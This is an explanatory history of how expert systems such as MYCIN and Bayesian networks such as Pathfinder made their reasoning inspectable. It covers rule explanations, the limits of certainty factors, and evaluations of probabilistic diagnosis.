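# What inspectable structure in expert systems and graphical models achieved

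## What were expert systems and graphical models, and what could be inspected in them?

An expert system is a computer program that applies a stored body of expert knowledge, usually if-then rules, to particular cases. A graphical model is a probability model in the form of a graph. The main kind in this history is the Bayesian network, whose nodes stand for uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which. Researchers built the first expert systems in the 1960s and developed Bayesian networks from the late 1970s. Unlike the neural networks that later displaced them, both store knowledge in a form that a person can open and read.

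### Rules and the engine that applies them

In 1972 a group at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the group's history of the project, divides such a program into two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, the general program that applies them to a case. Each rule has a premise and a conclusion, such as "if A and B hold, conclude C." Most of MYCIN's conclusions carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported or counted against them.

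Two of MYCIN's rules, in plain words, run roughly as follows:

- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.
- Rule 003: if the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism matches members of its family in how it grows in air, then there is strong evidence (0.9) for each matching member as its identity.

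An engine could run these rules forwards, from the laboratory results to the conclusions that follow. MYCIN mostly ran them backwards, from a goal to the questions needed to reach it, a method called backward chaining. Here the goal is to identify the organism. Rule 003 bears on identity, but its premise requires the family, so finding the family becomes a new goal. The engine looks up the rules that conclude something about the family and reaches Rule 037. Three of that rule's four conditions are already on record. No rule can supply the fourth, so the program prints a question to the doctor: did the patient acquire this infection in hospital? *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which this is question 15. If the answer is no, Rule 037 succeeds and supplies the family that Rule 003 requires.

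The engine contains no medical knowledge. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, describe how their colleague William van Melle replaced the medical rules with part of an automobile repair manual and, with fairly little further effort, built a small working adviser on car faults. Separating the engine from the rules also made the knowledge base easier to extend. MYCIN had about 200 rules by then, and no rule called another directly. The engine found each rule by its conclusion, so a new rule could simply be added to the list.

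### Bayesian networks

A rule specifies what the engine should conclude from some evidence, whereas a Bayesian network describes the situation that produced the evidence, and conclusions follow from it by probability theory. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose work laid the foundations of the method, drew this contrast in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry dating from 1997 (Pearl, 2011). He calls a Bayesian network a model of the environment, and calls rule-based systems and neural networks models of the reasoning process.

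The smallest useful network has two nodes, a disease and a test result, with an arrow from the disease to the result. Suppose that 1% of patients have the disease. That number, the prior, is the disease node's whole table. The test node's table has two entries: the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and for 5% of people without it. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

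Among 10,000 patients, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, as do 495 of the 9,900 without it. So 90 of the 585 patients who test positive have the disease, or about 15%. The arrow runs from disease to test, but the probability of disease can be calculated from the test result, so the same tables can be used for both prediction and diagnosis.

Larger networks work in the same manner. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The product of the matching table entries is the probability of any complete state of affairs:

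P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

*Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991) uses a household example with five true-or-false variables. When the family goes out, someone often leaves the outside light on and puts the dog in the yard. The dog also goes into the yard when it has bowel trouble, and its barking is usually audible from there. A complete probability table for the five variables needs 31 numbers, but the network needs only 10 because its missing arrows also carry information. For example, the lack of an arrow from "family out" to "hear barking" represents the assumption that the family's being out affects the barking only through where the dog is. Two copies of the network joined together need 21 numbers, while a complete table would need 1,023.

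Each of the ten numbers is easy to read. For example, the light is on 60% of the time if the family is out, and 5% of the time otherwise. Their combined effect is much harder to see. The chance that the family is out is 15% before any evidence. With the light on and no barking, it rises to 50%, and few readers would get that from the tables by eye.

### From DENDRAL to learned models

Expert systems began with DENDRAL, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer data. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call it the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation. MYCIN grew out of it in the 1970s. In the same decade, a group at the University of Pittsburgh took on all of internal medicine instead of one small part of it, as Miller,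 Pople and Myers recount in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. XCON, which worked out the parts list for orders of Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, brought rules into everyday commercial use from about 1980. Later in the 1980s, Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, moved medical diagnosis to Bayesian networks.

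Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, dates the expert-system era from the late 1960s to the late 1980s and the rise of machine learning, in which a program fits a model to data, to the late 1980s and 1990s. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came next, followed by large language models. Dhar points out that a program can learn if-then rules or a Bayesian network from data, just as it can learn the weights of a neural network, so a learned model need not be opaque. Explicit models did not disappear either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers how to describe the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate, still considers Bayesian networks manageable when they are small, but inadequate for the very large networks that its task requires.

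### Four senses of "inspectable"

People who call a system inspectable may mean that a reader can understand one part of it, trace one case through it, check the whole for gaps and contradictions, or find out why a part is there. A system can allow some of these but not others.

The easiest way to inspect these systems is to read a single part. MYCIN stored Rule 009 as a short expression in the programming language LISP, and a translation routine turned it into English: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. A microbiologist can read that and dispute it. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the Stanford physicians who supplied the early rules, examined and criticised single rules without difficulty. Davis and colleagues conceded that a few rules were obscure to a newcomer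 even in English, and found that a rule with more than about six conditions became unwieldy. An entry in a Bayesian network's table is as easy to read as a short rule. The corresponding part of a neural network is a weight, a number on the connection between two units, but Dhar describes what the network has learned as smeared across all the weights. Interpretability researchers try to recover meanings from such networks after training, whereas the author of a rule wrote its meaning down at the start.

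A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY at question 15 of a case, and the program would print Rule 037, showing which conditions were already established and which one was still open. Typing WHY again displayed Rule 003, the next rule up in the chain of reasoning. The command HOW traced the reasoning down to the evidence, sometimes ending at the doctor's own answer to an earlier question. The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not considered streptococcus, and learn that the relevant rule required a round organism and this one was not round. To explain steps MYCIN's inference engine had taken, the explanation program used a log of the engine's actions. To explain a step the engine had not taken, it also had to simulate how the engine selects and tries rules.

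However, the log covered only the work that rules performed. At first, ordinary program code chose the drugs, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the program could not justify its choice of therapy, the advice doctors came for, in the way it justified its diagnoses. A few years later William Clancey, a member of the group, rewrote that part so that it could produce explanations.

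Bayesian networks allow a comparable record. Pearl (2013), in *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from the 1980s, keeps two separate quantities on each link, one for support from causes and one for support from observed effects, so that a person can trace a probability back to its sources. An engineer can also log every multiplication in a neural network's run, but no line of that log is a step that a doctor could accept or reject. A language model can write a justification on request, but that text is another output of the same network and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

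Reading and tracing the rules cannot establish that the whole rule set is sound, because two rules can each look right and still conflict once other rules connect them. Davis and colleagues had only recently begun to work on this problem in 1975. A program can easily spot two rules that are identical except for their certainty factors. A conflict that runs through a chain of rules is harder to find, and because the rules are inexact, a checker can at most specify a range of consistent certainty factors.

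The probabilities in a Bayesian network's tables are guaranteed to be consistent with one another, provided that those in each table add up to 1 where they should. Other sets of probabilities can look reasonable but conflict. In Charniak's example, the probability of *a* given *b* is 0.7, that of *b* given *a* is 0.3, and that of *b* is 0.5, which together imply an impossible probability of about 1.17 for *a*. A network's probabilities can still be false, and the graph doesn't show causes that nobody thought to include. A large neural network has no list of conditions to compare, and testers mostly have to try inputs and examine the outputs.

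Being able to read a part of a system does not reveal the reason for it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that hold omens in if-then form. In one, if a horse enters a man's house and bites an ass or a man, the owner will die. The rule is easy to read but gives no grounds for believing it. Rule 009 has a better medical basis, but its text doesn't explain where the 0.8 came from either. As more experts joined the project, the MYCIN team added fields to the rules for the author's name, supporting literature and, for complicated rules, a prose justification. A weight in a neural network has no author or citation; training adjusted its value to reduce error on the data.

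### What MYCIN's designers promised

The designers wanted these systems to be inspectable for practical reasons. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) claim at the start of *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. They add that clear explanations let an expert check the reasoning and find where the knowledge base needs refinement or additions. Davis and colleagues had already blamed the failure of some earlier programs on obscure reasoning, which left users to accept or reject advice without being able to find out its basis. They did not want MYCIN to be a "black box", and gave this as perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic rules over a purely statistical method.

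Experts were meant to correct the program case by case. An expert runs a consultation and notices that the program has identified the wrong organism or chosen a poor drug. The expert then goes back through the program's steps, approving or correcting each one, until they find a faulty rule or discover that one is missing. Davis and colleagues thought this was far easier than answering an open request such as "tell me about bacteremia" (bacteria in the blood).

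MYCIN's designers had little evidence for the promise when they made it. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists seven requirements for a program that doctors would accept, including that it explain its advice and that its knowledge be easy to modify, and acknowledges that the list was based largely on the designers' own intuitions and observations. Formal studies of physicians' attitudes came later. Davis and colleagues also recognised that they were assuming that a display of rules amounts to a reasonable explanation, and that they could hardly prove it. In 1975 they could report that asking the program what it had done had become easier than tracing through the code by hand, but this was the judgement of the people who had written the code.

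## What did a reader learn from a rule?

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the group's history of the project, reports that Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's designers, first added a RULE command that printed the current rule as LISP code. At their weekly meetings, the researchers recognised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with the WHY command and added HOW.

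### The steroids rule in a consultation

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Question 23 is whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times, and each time the program prints the next rule up the chain:

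- Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids (a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, "steroids" for short).
- Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

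The program has already established the first three conditions of Rule 543, and question 23 can settle the fourth. When the doctor answers no, Rules 343 and 395 rule out steroids, and Rule 543 fails.

After the consultation, the doctor can ask whether the program considered steroids. The program replies that the fourth condition of Rule 543 was already known to be false. If the doctor asks how this was established, the program cites Rule 395 and question 23. A doctor who knew that the patient was taking steroids could find the source of the mistake with these two questions.

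The program produced these answers by looking up its rules and its log of the case. It treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed the current fact and the goal that rule served. Davis himself pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense. It could not tell a doctor why Rule 395 is true, or why it was asking about weakened defences at that point rather than later.

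### What GUIDON's students needed

Clancey ran into these limits when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected simply to apply the existing explanation facility, and found it "completely surprising" how little it could do for a student. Students lack the training that lets doctors supply the reason for Rule 543 themselves. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* similarly says that the designer of a teaching program can't assume users already know most of the rules and only need reminding.

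Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into support (why a rule is true), structure (how its concepts are classified) and strategy (the plan for choosing the next goal). The support for Rule 543 is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. The structure is that taking steroids is one of several ways to become a compromised host, and that the three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Together, these facts show that Rule 543 is an instance of the general principle that weakened defences suggest unusual organisms in bacterial meningitis.

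MYCIN's knowledge base did not contain that principle. Another rule linked a low white blood cell count to the same three organisms, but neither rule showed that the two were based on the same idea. Clancey observes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later version of his analysis, that the knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The rule's author also built a small, unstated plan into the order of the conditions, which look like a list of evidence. The four conditions of Rule 543 could logically come in any order, but the engine tested them from first to last. It therefore established meningitis before testing whether the meningitis was bacterial, and did both before checking the condition about steroids.

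Rule 535, which links alcoholism to two causes of bacterial meningitis, requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age limit was meant to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, on the assumption that children are not, but a reader might mistake it for a medical finding.

Some of MYCIN's rules existed mainly to control others. Rule 092 was in effect the main program, written in the same if-then form as the rules about bacteria. Its conditions were instructions to gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determine whether the organisms found needed treatment, and consider what other organisms the treatment should cover. Its conclusion was to choose the best therapy.

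The order of the rules themselves had no medical meaning. For each goal, the engine tried the relevant rules in numerical order, the order in which the team had entered them, which Clancey calls "fixed, but completely arbitrary." This order could determine whether the program asked about alcoholism before steroids. In one consultation he reproduces, the program asks in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, whether the infection began in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. Nobody had built a diagnostic method into that sequence for a student to find.

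The program followed a sensible higher-level plan, but Clancey had to reconstruct it. He drew the rules as a tree hanging from Rule 092 and listed the goals in the order the engine settled them. The program first established whether there was an infection and of what kind. It then checked the cultures for contamination and significant growth, identified the organism, and considered organisms the cultures had not shown. For meningitis, it moved from the general disease to the bacterial form and then to particular bacteria. No single rule contained this plan, although a teacher would want to explain it.

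These omissions affected maintenance as well as teaching. Rule 500 is a table that converts the protein level in spinal fluid, across five ranges, into certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. An expert summarised it for Clancey in a sentence: below 40, think of a virus; above 100, think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Clancey thought that a physician new to MYCIN would need an explanation like this before changing the table. When he later reorganised the rules, he spent many hours with their original authors working out what the conditions were for. The designers had promised that experts could read and correct the knowledge base. Experts could do this for single rules, but much of the knowledge base's design was still known only to its authors.

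### The tetracycline rule

Another of MYCIN's rules, in Clancey's version, was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he wrote an essay about the rule in April 1975, a few months after joining the project. He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct.

The missing argument is that tetracycline binds to growing bone (chelation) and discolours the child's permanent teeth, which most people consider undesirable, so the doctor should avoid the drug. Rule authors left out such steps because the steps hardly vary from one patient to the next and the program could give good advice without them. The authors may not have gone through the steps themselves. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason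 only slowly and tentatively.

The reason for a rule matters most when someone should break it. A doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline to a child if the infection may kill the child and the drug will only stain the child's teeth. Someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making that exception. Clancey also describes a fungal meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley but that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the organism there. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, but MYCIN's rules could not accommodate it.

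Recording the reasons for a rule is hard because an explanation has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline argument could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey proposed stopping once the explanation reaches something the listener already accepts, such as that nobody wants black teeth. An explanation that satisfies the listener can still be false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this account, but Clancey still thought it a useful memory aid. So a correct rule can come with a false justification, and a reader who finds the justification convincing may not notice.

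### McDermott's warning about labels

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott had already attacked the related habit of giving parts of programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and argued that a programmer who uses them assumes what he ought to demonstrate and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

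He also proposed a test, quoted in the essay *Truly Part of You*, of replacing a program's key labels with meaningless symbols and seeing whether the program still looks impressive. His example was a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

MYCIN's Rule 009, the rule that identifies *Neisseria*, is a fair subject for the test because Scott and colleagues print its stored form. Its two conditions and its conclusion are:

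```
(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)
(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

With new names for the medical terms, they become:

```
(SAME CNTXT G1 G2)
(SAME CNTXT G3 G4)
(CONCLUDE CNTXT G5 G6 TALLY 800)
```

If a programmer made the same substitutions throughout the system, the engine would reach the same conclusions as before. But the doctor would not understand the program, which would now prompt for the G1 of the organism and report that its G5 was probably G6. The doctor needs the labels to know what to type and how to read the answer. Someone at a microscope sees that the organism is round, and the doctor knows what *Neisseria* is and what it can do to a patient.

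The symbols would still have some meaning after the change. MYCIN's tables listed *Neisseria meningitidis* among the organisms likely to be found in the throat, and ranked penicillin first among the drugs for treating it in the blood. Such links were enough for the program to give advice. But a microbiologist associates much more with the word *Neisseria*, and may assume that the program contains that knowledge too.

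McDermott's test exposes exaggerated claims about what a program understands. It cannot show whether Rule 009 is medically right, because that depends on the bacteria, not on their names. MYCIN's builders were still open to the charge of exaggeration. Clancey recalls that in 1975 he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a more accurate label was "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

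### Attempts to record the reasons

Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate from the medical knowledge. MYCIN already allowed meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule gave rules that mentioned Enterobacteriaceae some priority over rules that mentioned gram-positive rods. This improved the order in which MYCIN used its rules, but the meta-rule didn't state the principle behind that order, which is to consider common causes first.

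NEOMYCIN's meta-rules stated such principles in general terms. One of them, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them," comes after the meta-rule for common causes. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the organisms classed as unusual causes, finds the gram-negative rods among them, and determines that a low white cell count would be relevant. But it first asks a broader question, whether the patient is a compromised host, as an efficient physician would. A student can now learn the reason for this order and apply it to other diseases.

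The separation made explanation harder in one respect. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that translating NEOMYCIN's rules into English no longer gave useful explanations, because a general meta-rule contains nothing about the patient. The program had to work out how each meta-rule applied to the case. Clancey later saw another drawback. The more precisely a designer specifies when a meta-rule applies, the more information the program has to check, and it may then fail to use the meta-rule where it would have helped.

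William Swartout's approach was to record the reasons while the program was being written. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an ordinary expert system to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used an existing version and asked questions aloud. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, the experimenter had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

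In XPLAIN, a person supplies a model of causes and effects and general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer derives the advice program from them. Under a principle about drug toxicity, the automatic programmer looks for any finding that can contribute, along with the drug, to the same dangerous outcome, and writes a check that reduces the dose if the patient has that finding. In the model, digitalis makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set the rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood have the same effect, so the automatic programmer writes a check for each and records how it derived them.

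When the older adviser asked for the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. MYCIN gave the same kind of answer. XPLAIN replied to the same question that high calcium, like low potassium, increases this tendency in the heart, and that the program would reduce the dose if it found high calcium.

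Programmers who write explanations by hand can forget to update them when the program changes. XPLAIN avoided this by deriving both the program and its explanations from the same record. But an error in the causal model would produce wrong advice with a matching justification. The system asked the developer for any numerical weights the model needed, so those numbers still had no derivation. XPLAIN also did not address confusion over what a question meant. In the 1979 trials, one user did not know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady, even though the labels were in plain English.

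Even a good causal explanation can be too long for one reader and too short for another. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that adjusted the detail to the user. Wallis and Shortliffe gave each concept in a causal chain a score for complexity and another for importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentioned concepts whose complexity lay between the user's rating and two points above it. It always mentioned the two ends of the chain and added any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's rating.

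One example explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. A user at level 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the explanation adds the breakdown of bone and the rise of calcium in the urine. A user at level 6 gets a longer chain without asking, including the cells that break down bone. High blood calcium is too simple to be included at that level based on its complexity, but it stays in because of its importance. The system's builder set all these scores by hand, so the quality of an explanation depended on the builder's judgement of what readers would find difficult.

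Wallis and Shortliffe also distinguished between rules that run from cause to effect and rules that run from effect to cause. For example, bilirubin, a pigment from broken-down red blood cells, may appear in the fluid around a fetus because the fetus's red cells are being destroyed. To explain the inference from pigment to disease, their program describes how the disease produces the pigment and then lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid, so a reader can see why the conclusion is uncertain. A MYCIN rule gave only a certainty factor, and according to Clancey, that number could also reflect how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

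Clancey at first thought of the support for a rule as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he instead called it a design rationale, an account of why people had built a model in a particular way, and thought that any number of such accounts could support or oppose the same rule as circumstances changed. He wanted a rationale to record what had gone wrong when people used the previous version, so that they could improve the next one. XPLAIN's record fits this description only in part, because its reasons actually produced the program. They show where the program's advice came from, but a doctor still has to judge whether that advice is medically correct.

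Clancey also came to think that whether people can see into a system, as into a "glass box," depends on how its design relates to the practices of the community that uses it. This fits what happened with GUIDON, where rules that made sense to an infectious disease specialist left students without an explanation. He wrote that if he had held this view in 1975, he would have taken MYCIN into the medical school before building a tutor. He would have shown students cases it handled well, then challenged them to find new patients in the clinic on whom it failed and to explain why.

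## Did Bayesian networks make uncertain reasoning easier to check?

Anyone could read a certainty factor in MYCIN, such as the 0.4 for *E. coli* in the steroids rule. To check a conclusion, though, a doctor also had to know what the number meant and what the engine did when several rules supported the same conclusion. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published the arithmetic of their scheme in 1975, and other researchers soon found serious faults in it.

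### The arithmetic of certainty factors

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainty factors *a* and *b*, the engine combines them with the formula

a + b(1 − a)

Two rules with factors of 0.4 and 0.2 give a combined factor of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The second rule closes a fifth of the gap between 0.4 and certainty. The total can't exceed 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect it.

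The formula doesn't account for whether the two pieces of evidence are separate. If two rules each add 0.4 because of the same underlying observation, the engine computes 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, although the evidence justifies only 0.4. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates this with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths, and then a listener learns that all three reports came from one telephone interview. The listener should now be less confident, but the formula gives the same total as for three independent reports.

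Shortliffe and Buchanan had presented their scheme as an alternative to probability theory. In a 1976 critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams proved that a substantial part of it was probability theory with added assumptions. In the original definition, a positive factor is the proportion by which evidence reduces the probability that a hypothesis is false. If evidence raises the probability of a disease from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability that the patient does not have it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of three quarters, so the factor is 0.75. The formula for combining factors follows from Bayes' rule, but only if the findings are statistically independent among patients in general, among those with the disease, and among those without it.

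These assumptions restrict the numbers in a way that experts were unlikely to notice. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease and one finding has a factor of 0.7 for it. By Adams's argument, a second independent finding can have a factor of at most about 0.04, because a larger one would push the probability of the disease above 1.

Adams also showed that MYCIN could rank diagnoses in the wrong order, because it compared them by certainty factor, which measures a change in belief rather than the belief itself. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5, while the second disease's is 0.75.

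In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1986 paper, Heckerman (2013) found that the original definition also made the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. His example had a hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.4, one finding in favour with a factor of 0.7 and one against with a factor of −0.5. Applying the favourable finding first gives a final probability of 0.41, while applying the unfavourable one first gives 0.76.

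Heckerman then worked out what sort of number could have the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, including that the order of the findings should not matter. He proved that it must depend only on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is with the disease than without it. The findings must also be independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Independence among patients without the disease almost never holds when a patient has exactly one of three or more possible diseases. Patients without disease A are then a mixture of those with B and those with C. Two findings that are common in B and rare in C will tend to occur together in this mixture, even if they are unrelated within each disease.

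Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, give a simpler example with three jars of jelly beans. One jar holds a black bean and a white bean, another two white beans, and the third two black beans. A player picks a jar at random and draws beans one at a time, putting each back. If the first bean is black, the mixed jar is no more or less likely than before, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" needs a factor of 0. If the player has already drawn a white bean, the black bean proves that the jar is mixed, so the same rule needs a factor of 1, but a rule can have only one factor.

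The questions the MYCIN team used to get the numbers from experts added to the confusion. Heckerman reports that they included "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?" The first suggests a belief and the second a change in belief, so two experts could both answer 0.8 and mean different things.

MYCIN gave good advice despite these faults. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that the method could fail in other fields. A doctor could not have found the faults by reading the rules one at a time, because they lay in how the engine combined the rules. Adams and Heckerman could find them with pencil and paper because Shortliffe and Buchanan had written the method down.

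### Missing arrows as claims

Heckerman and Horvitz proposed Bayesian networks as a better way to represent such dependencies. In their main example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the drive home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, so he should now think a burglary less likely. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" would need one factor with the news and another without it. Heckerman and Horvitz could represent this with rules only by writing a separate one for almost every combination of phone call and announcement. If Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues.

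In the network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the earthquake to the radio announcement, and from the alarm to the phone call. As in Charniak's household network, a missing arrow is an assumption. Having no arrow from burglary to phone call means that, once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, the burglary has no bearing on whether the neighbour calls. Someone who thinks the neighbour might have seen a burglar climbing through the window can dispute this and add an arrow. MYCIN's formula made comparable assumptions about every pair of rules, but nobody had written them in the knowledge base, and an expert who disagreed with one could not remove it.

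The numbers in the network's tables also have a definite meaning. For example, one is the probability that the alarm rings during an earthquake when there is no burglary, which someone could in principle compare with records. In medicine, the numbers are usually probabilities of a finding given a disease. Heckerman notes that physicians prefer to estimate in this direction, from cause to effect. A disease produces a symptom at a fairly stable rate, but the chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease depends on how common that disease and the other possible causes are. MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to conclusion, so its experts had to estimate in the opposite direction.

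### Pathfinder

The best test of these ideas in a large medical system was Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983. It helped general pathologists identify diseases from slices of lymph node under a microscope. General pathologists often got these diagnoses wrong. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists changed the diagnoses for certain diseases up to 65% of the time.

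Pathfinder, which later used a Bayesian network, first combined findings with a formula identical to MYCIN's a + b(1 − a). The researchers then switched to Bayes' rule without telling the pathologist who had supplied the system's knowledge and was testing it. After several cases he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman (2013) followed this up on 24 cases in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a study from 1988, using the pathologist's own judgement of each case as the standard. Bayes' rule led to a diagnosis that matched this standard in 17 cases, and the first method did so in 12. A third method, closer to Heckerman's probabilistic version of certainty factors, also matched it in 17, although the pathologist gave its probabilities lower ratings than those from Bayes' rule. The first method's poor result doesn't show how MYCIN would have done,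 because Pathfinder's inputs to the formula were the probabilities of a disease given each finding. Every new finding therefore counted the disease's overall frequency again.

The fuller evaluation compared two later versions that both used probability theory. Pathfinder 1 assumed that all findings were independent once the disease was known. This was false. In some diseases, for example, finding many follicles (round clusters of cells) makes it much more likely that the channels between them have been destroyed. Pathfinder 2 used a Bayesian network to represent such dependencies. Its central node represented the disease and had over 60 possible values, and over 100 more nodes represented microscopic and other findings. The node for the number of dividing cells outside the follicles had only one arrow, which came from the disease. This represented the expert's belief that, once the disease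 was known, the other findings had no bearing on that number.

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) report in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* that they were uncomfortable judging some of the independencies across so many diseases at once. So they built many small networks, each for telling a few diseases apart, and used an algorithm to merge them. The merged network needed 74,854 probabilities. Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist, assessed 13,736 of them, and software derived the rest from his groupings of diseases that shared the same probabilities for a finding. He spent 39 hours on this, or about ten seconds per number.

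Heckerman and Nathwani evaluated the two versions on 53 consecutive cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Another pathologist, who had recently trained with him, looked at the slides and entered what she saw into both versions. Nathwani then saw her findings and the two sets of probabilities, unlabeled and in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how well each set matched his own beliefs.

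| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the system | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert assessed | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Approximate hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Mean expert rating (out of 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the expert's standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The difference in ratings was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Heckerman and Nathwani then examined every case where the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points and searched the knowledge bases for the reason. Pathfinder 2 did better in 12 of these cases and worse in 3.

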